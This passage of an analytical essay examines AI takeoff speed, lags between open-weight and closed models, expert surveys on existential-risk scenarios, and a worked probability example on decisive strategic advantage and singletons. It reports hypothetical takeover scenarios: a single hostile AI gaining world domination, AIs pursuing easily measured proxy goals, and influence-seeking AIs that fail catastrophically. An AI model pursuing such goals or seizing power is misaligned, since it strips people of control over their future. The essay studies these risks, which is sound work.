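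*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open models had a longer lag on the private ones. Epoch suggests this may be because developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. If so, most published estimates of the lag are too low.

| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
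| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
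| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | Some time after January 2025 | 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, 4 to 6 on public ones |

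### Have the lags shrunk as progress sped up?

AI progress has accelerated once since these records began. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If copying had sped up as much as research, the lags should have fallen by almost half.

There is no clear sign that the lag of open-weight models is shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from three months to four. Raschka's lags at release also show no steady decline: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1. AISI measured a shorter lag in cyber skills in 2026 than in 2025, but Barry's later estimate is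 near the top of AISI's new range, and Barry and AISI used different tests.

If the lag in months has stayed about the same, followers are further behind in capability than they used to be. A four-month lag amounts to nearly five points at the present rate of progress, but only about two and a half at the rate before April 2024. This gives some, but weak, support to the link from faster progress to a larger lead, at least for the lead of a few closed developers over everyone else. Epoch's first average covers periods both before and after the acceleration, and the gap it measured in points barely changed, from about seven to eight. The evidence also comes from a single speed-up of 90 percent.

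The lag may also depend on what the leaders do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between capabilities that Chinese models get from Chinese talent, data and chips and those that derive from the United States. The latter come through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They therefore think it is more important to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

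This makes a stable lag harder to interpret. A follower may stay six months behind because it is nearly as good at research as the leader, or because it learns a great deal from each model the leader releases. In the second case, but not the first, the lag could grow if the leader stopped releasing its models. A leader that slowed down would also slow such a follower to some extent. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

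### What the measured gaps leave out

Public releases don't show how far each company has got. Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate their lead over open-weight models. The figures could also overstate or understate one closed developer's lead over another. A company that appears to be eight days behind may be ahead if it has a better unreleased model, or further behind if its rival has one.

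Users can also have different levels of access to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. For a military or cyber advantage, the version without those safeguards would matter more than the one most people can buy.

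A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, because the closed models it matched came out by February 2026. In April two others, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

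Benchmark scores also don't measure power. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Benchmarks also don't measure a rival's military capabilities, such as its submarines, so these measurements provide evidence about the link from speed to lead but very little about the link from lead to DSA.

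Finally, present progress is not a takeoff in Bostrom's sense. The best score has risen along a roughly straight line since September 2024, and Pimpale expects that extrapolating from large language models gives a takeoff of months to years at most speeds. If a takeoff lasting days began tomorrow, open-weight developers three to seven months behind would not catch up before it ended. But the leader would also have to complete the takeoff before the other closed developers caught up, and in November 2026 the nearest of them was publicly no more than about a week behind, the lag between Alder and Birch.

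## Expert estimates and the arithmetic of linked assumptions

Benchmarks and historical cases leave much uncertain about how a takeoff would go, so several groups have asked researchers for estimates. The meaning of each answer depends on which ideas the question combines.

### A survey of AI risk scenarios

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and estimated the chance that each of five scenarios was responsible. They could also give a figure for "other scenarios".

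The first option, "Superintelligence", was the classic scenario in which a single AI system with hostile goals "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination" and leaves a future with very little that people value. Two others came from Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In one, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure rather than what people actually want, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future. In the other, training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. The last two options were war between humans, made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse of AI.

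On average, respondents gave 16 percent to "Superintelligence", 18 percent to the scenario with easily measured goals and 16 percent to the one with influence-seeking AIs. Their answers varied widely. The middle half for "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 percent, and each scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

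The 16 percent applies only to the "Superintelligence" scenario, which combines a rapid rise, a single AI, a DSA, hostile goals and a ruined future, so it doesn't measure how likely a fast takeoff or a single winner is. A respondent who was certain of a fast takeoff but expected several superintelligences, as in "Flash economy", could have given the scenario zero probability. The scenario also excludes a slow takeoff that one AI wins, because its description says "quickly", and a dictator who used AI to conquer the world would probably count as misuse instead.

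The figure also leaves out every takeoff that ends well, because respondents were assuming a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a summary of the same survey, the median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent. Someone who gave 10 percent to a catastrophe and 16 percent of that to "Superintelligence" would put the chance of a "Superintelligence" catastrophe at 1.6 percent. To be consistent, this person must put the chance of a fast takeoff at 1.6 percent or more, but could put it as high as 100 percent.

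Astral Codex Ten's retelling also changes the package by describing the first option as ending with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs. Three AIs that divided up the Earth might fit this description, but not the survey's "single AI system".

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett warn against reading this as declining belief in fast takeoff, since respondents may have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. They also think it was probably a mistake to name the option after Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios.

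### Surveys that ask about one idea at a time

Other surveys have asked about speed alone. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some of their questions were about the two years after machines could first do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions by the end of that period, and a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would have sped up dramatically. Another question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. A journalist could report any of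 these three figures as the chance of a fast takeoff.

The 10 percent figure was the same in 2016, although the date by which researchers expected an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 in the meantime. So people can change their minds about when it will arrive without changing their minds about how quickly it will improve afterwards.

The older survey that Bostrom co-wrote, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, also found a median estimate of 10 percent for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and 75 percent within thirty years. By definition, a takeoff that lasts days is over within two years, and Bostrom's book sets a higher bar for superintelligence than the survey did. So a respondent who gave 10 percent for two years can't consistently give more than 10 percent to a fast takeoff in the book's sense.

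The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures from an earlier starting point, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates there a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows in less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it follows in less than three. The model itself produced 26 and 43 percent, and Lifland raised both figures, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

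METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on the likelihood and consequences of faster AI progress. They questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other forecasting questions. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent, that AI would progress at three times its 2018–2024 pace over a two-year period before 2029. On the assumption that AI became better than human researchers at month-long projects, the estimates rose to 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters, so the two groups nearly agreed on the chance of such a speed-up.

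The experts and superforecasters disagreed about its effects. The experts' median was above 18 percent for each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. But the experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so some of the disagreement may be about what the condition meant rather than what it would cause.

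Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* asked experts about concentration directly, collecting 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, between April and June 2026. Of the respondents, 46 percent expected the ability to build frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035, and 54 percent expected it to have spread. Few chose the middle of the scale. But the "concentrated" end of the scale meant two or three capable actors, so even the most extreme answer doesn't show that a respondent expects a unipolar world. The 46 percent is also the share of respondents who expected concentration, not the probability they gave it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the judgements of more than 270 experts, treats the centralization of power as a risk in its own right, separate from the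 speed of progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring a link, because it reports experts' answers to the same question under two assumptions. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

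These figures still don't measure the link from fast takeoff to takeover. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. If it reached that level in 2029 and then stopped improving, progress would have been rapid without any takeoff in Bostrom's sense. The survey also defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which excludes a bloodless takeover but includes a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI. Grace and colleagues asked about something closer to takeover, human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median estimates were 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording. But people could lose power in this way to many competing AIs, none of which had a DSA.

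None of these questions covers the probability of a DSA given a fast takeoff, or of a singleton given a DSA. Both are needed to calculate how likely the classic scenario is.

### A worked example

The following inputs are made up to show how the arithmetic works. "Fast" refers only to how long a takeoff lasts, and a DSA counts only if a single actor has it before any singleton exists.

- The chance of a fast takeoff is 0.4.
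- The chance of a DSA is 0.5 if takeoff is fast and 0.1 if it isn't.
- The chance that the holder of a DSA forms a singleton is 0.8, whatever the speed.

Multiplying along each branch gives six possible outcomes:

| Takeoff | DSA? | Singleton through a DSA? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Fast | Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Fast | No | No | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
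| Not fast | Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.048 |
| Not fast | Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012 |
| Not fast | No | No | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

The classic scenario, which combines a fast takeoff, a DSA and a singleton, has a probability of 0.16. Adding up the rows gives a probability of 0.26 for a DSA and 0.208 for a singleton that comes through one. The 0.208 excludes singletons that states form by agreement.

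Multiplying the three totals (0.4 × 0.26 × 0.208) gives about 0.02, less than a seventh of the right answer, because it treats the three ideas as independent. In the example, a fast takeoff makes a DSA five times as likely. A sceptic can easily make this mistake by listing the assumptions of the classic scenario, giving each a modest probability and multiplying the probabilities.

The opposite mistake is to treat an empirical link as a definitional one. Suppose someone reads "fast takeoff" as already including a DSA but keeps the figure of 0.4. That person skips the middle step and gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, twice the correct answer. The two mistakes give answers that differ by a factor of about 15, although both start from the same beliefs.

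Looking only at the full package also misses the 0.048 probability of a singleton without a fast takeoff, which is 23 percent of the table's total probability of a singleton. If it became clear that takeoff would be slow, the chance of a singleton would fall from 0.208 to 0.08, or about one in twelve. Someone who believed that a DSA requires a fast takeoff would wrongly put that chance at zero.

The same table can help compare policies. A measure that guaranteed a slow takeoff would reduce the chance of a singleton to 0.08, if it changed nothing else. A measure that did not affect takeoff speed but halved the chance of a DSA at either speed, perhaps by protecting nuclear deterrents, would reduce it to 0.104. With these inputs, the second measure does almost as well as the first, which would be hard to see from a single forecast of the combined outcome.

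### The same beliefs under different names

Two forecasters, Ruth and Henry, agree with every row of the table. Ruth uses "fast takeoff" for any takeoff that is over quickly. Henry uses it to mean something like Hanson's local explosion, so he doesn't count a quick takeoff without a DSA.

| | Ruth | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "fast takeoff" | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a DSA, given a "fast takeoff" | 0.5 | 1 |
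| Chance of a singleton, given a "fast takeoff" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a "fast takeoff" that leads to a singleton | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If a survey asked both for the chance of a fast takeoff, Henry's answer would be half of Ruth's, although they expect the same things to happen. The average of their answers, 0.3, would not estimate the probability of any particular event. Each forecaster's numbers work on their own, but a reader who took Ruth's 0.4 from one report and Henry's 0.8 from another would multiply them and get 0.32, which both forecasters would reject.

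Matching estimates can be just as misleading. If Henry also said 0.4, he and Ruth would seem to agree, but he would think a quick takeoff with a DSA twice as likely as she does.

Survey respondents can give very different answers to questions that seem almost equivalent. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, the date for occupations should not be later, but it was 69 years later. The questions also differed in other ways, since only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace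 and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. It suggests that forecasters may not treat one phrase as implying another even when it does by definition, so it is risky to take the probabilities for linked assumptions from different surveys.

### Are packaged scenarios still useful?

A story about a single AI that quickly takes over the world is much easier to picture than a conditional probability. Respondents who are asked about the whole story also don't have to multiply probabilities, which people often get wrong. And this combination of assumptions may be the one that matters most. In the worked example, 77 percent of the singletons come from a fast takeoff, so someone who wants to prevent a singleton and has time to study only one route has good reason to study fast takeoff.

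This is a reasonable defence of writing such stories, but a weaker defence of using them as survey options. We can't tell whether the package is the most likely route to a singleton without also estimating the other route. The package isn't the most likely outcome overall either, since more than half of the probability in the example is in the row with none of the three ideas. Vivid stories can also mislead, because people often judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one, even though added detail can't make a story more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

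Bundling several claims into one position can also hide agreement between experts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts people who expect the first actor with superintelligence to dominate the world in a different camp from people who expect humanity to lose control of it. The two camps largely agree on how fast and how far AI will progress, and differ mainly on whether anyone will be able to control it. Counting only the first camp would therefore greatly understate how many experts expect rapid progress.

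Scenarios can be vivid without tying the ideas together. CFG's set, for example, varies speed and concentration separately. A commenter on the survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett proposed going further by listing dimensions, such as takeoff speed and type of AI, and rating the likelihood of each possible value. The drawback is that this produced tens of millions of combinations before any ratings had narrowed them down.

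Separate ratings would not be enough in any case. Given only the totals from the worked example, 0.4 for a fast takeoff, 0.26 for a DSA and 0.208 for a singleton formed through a DSA, the probability of the classic scenario could be anything from 0 to 0.208. Finding the right figure requires conditional questions, but only a few for these three ideas. A survey could tell the vivid story first and then ask how likely a fast takeoff is, how likely a DSA is with and without a fast takeoff, and how likely the holder of a DSA is to form a singleton. If that last probability might depend on takeoff speed, the survey would need a fifth question.
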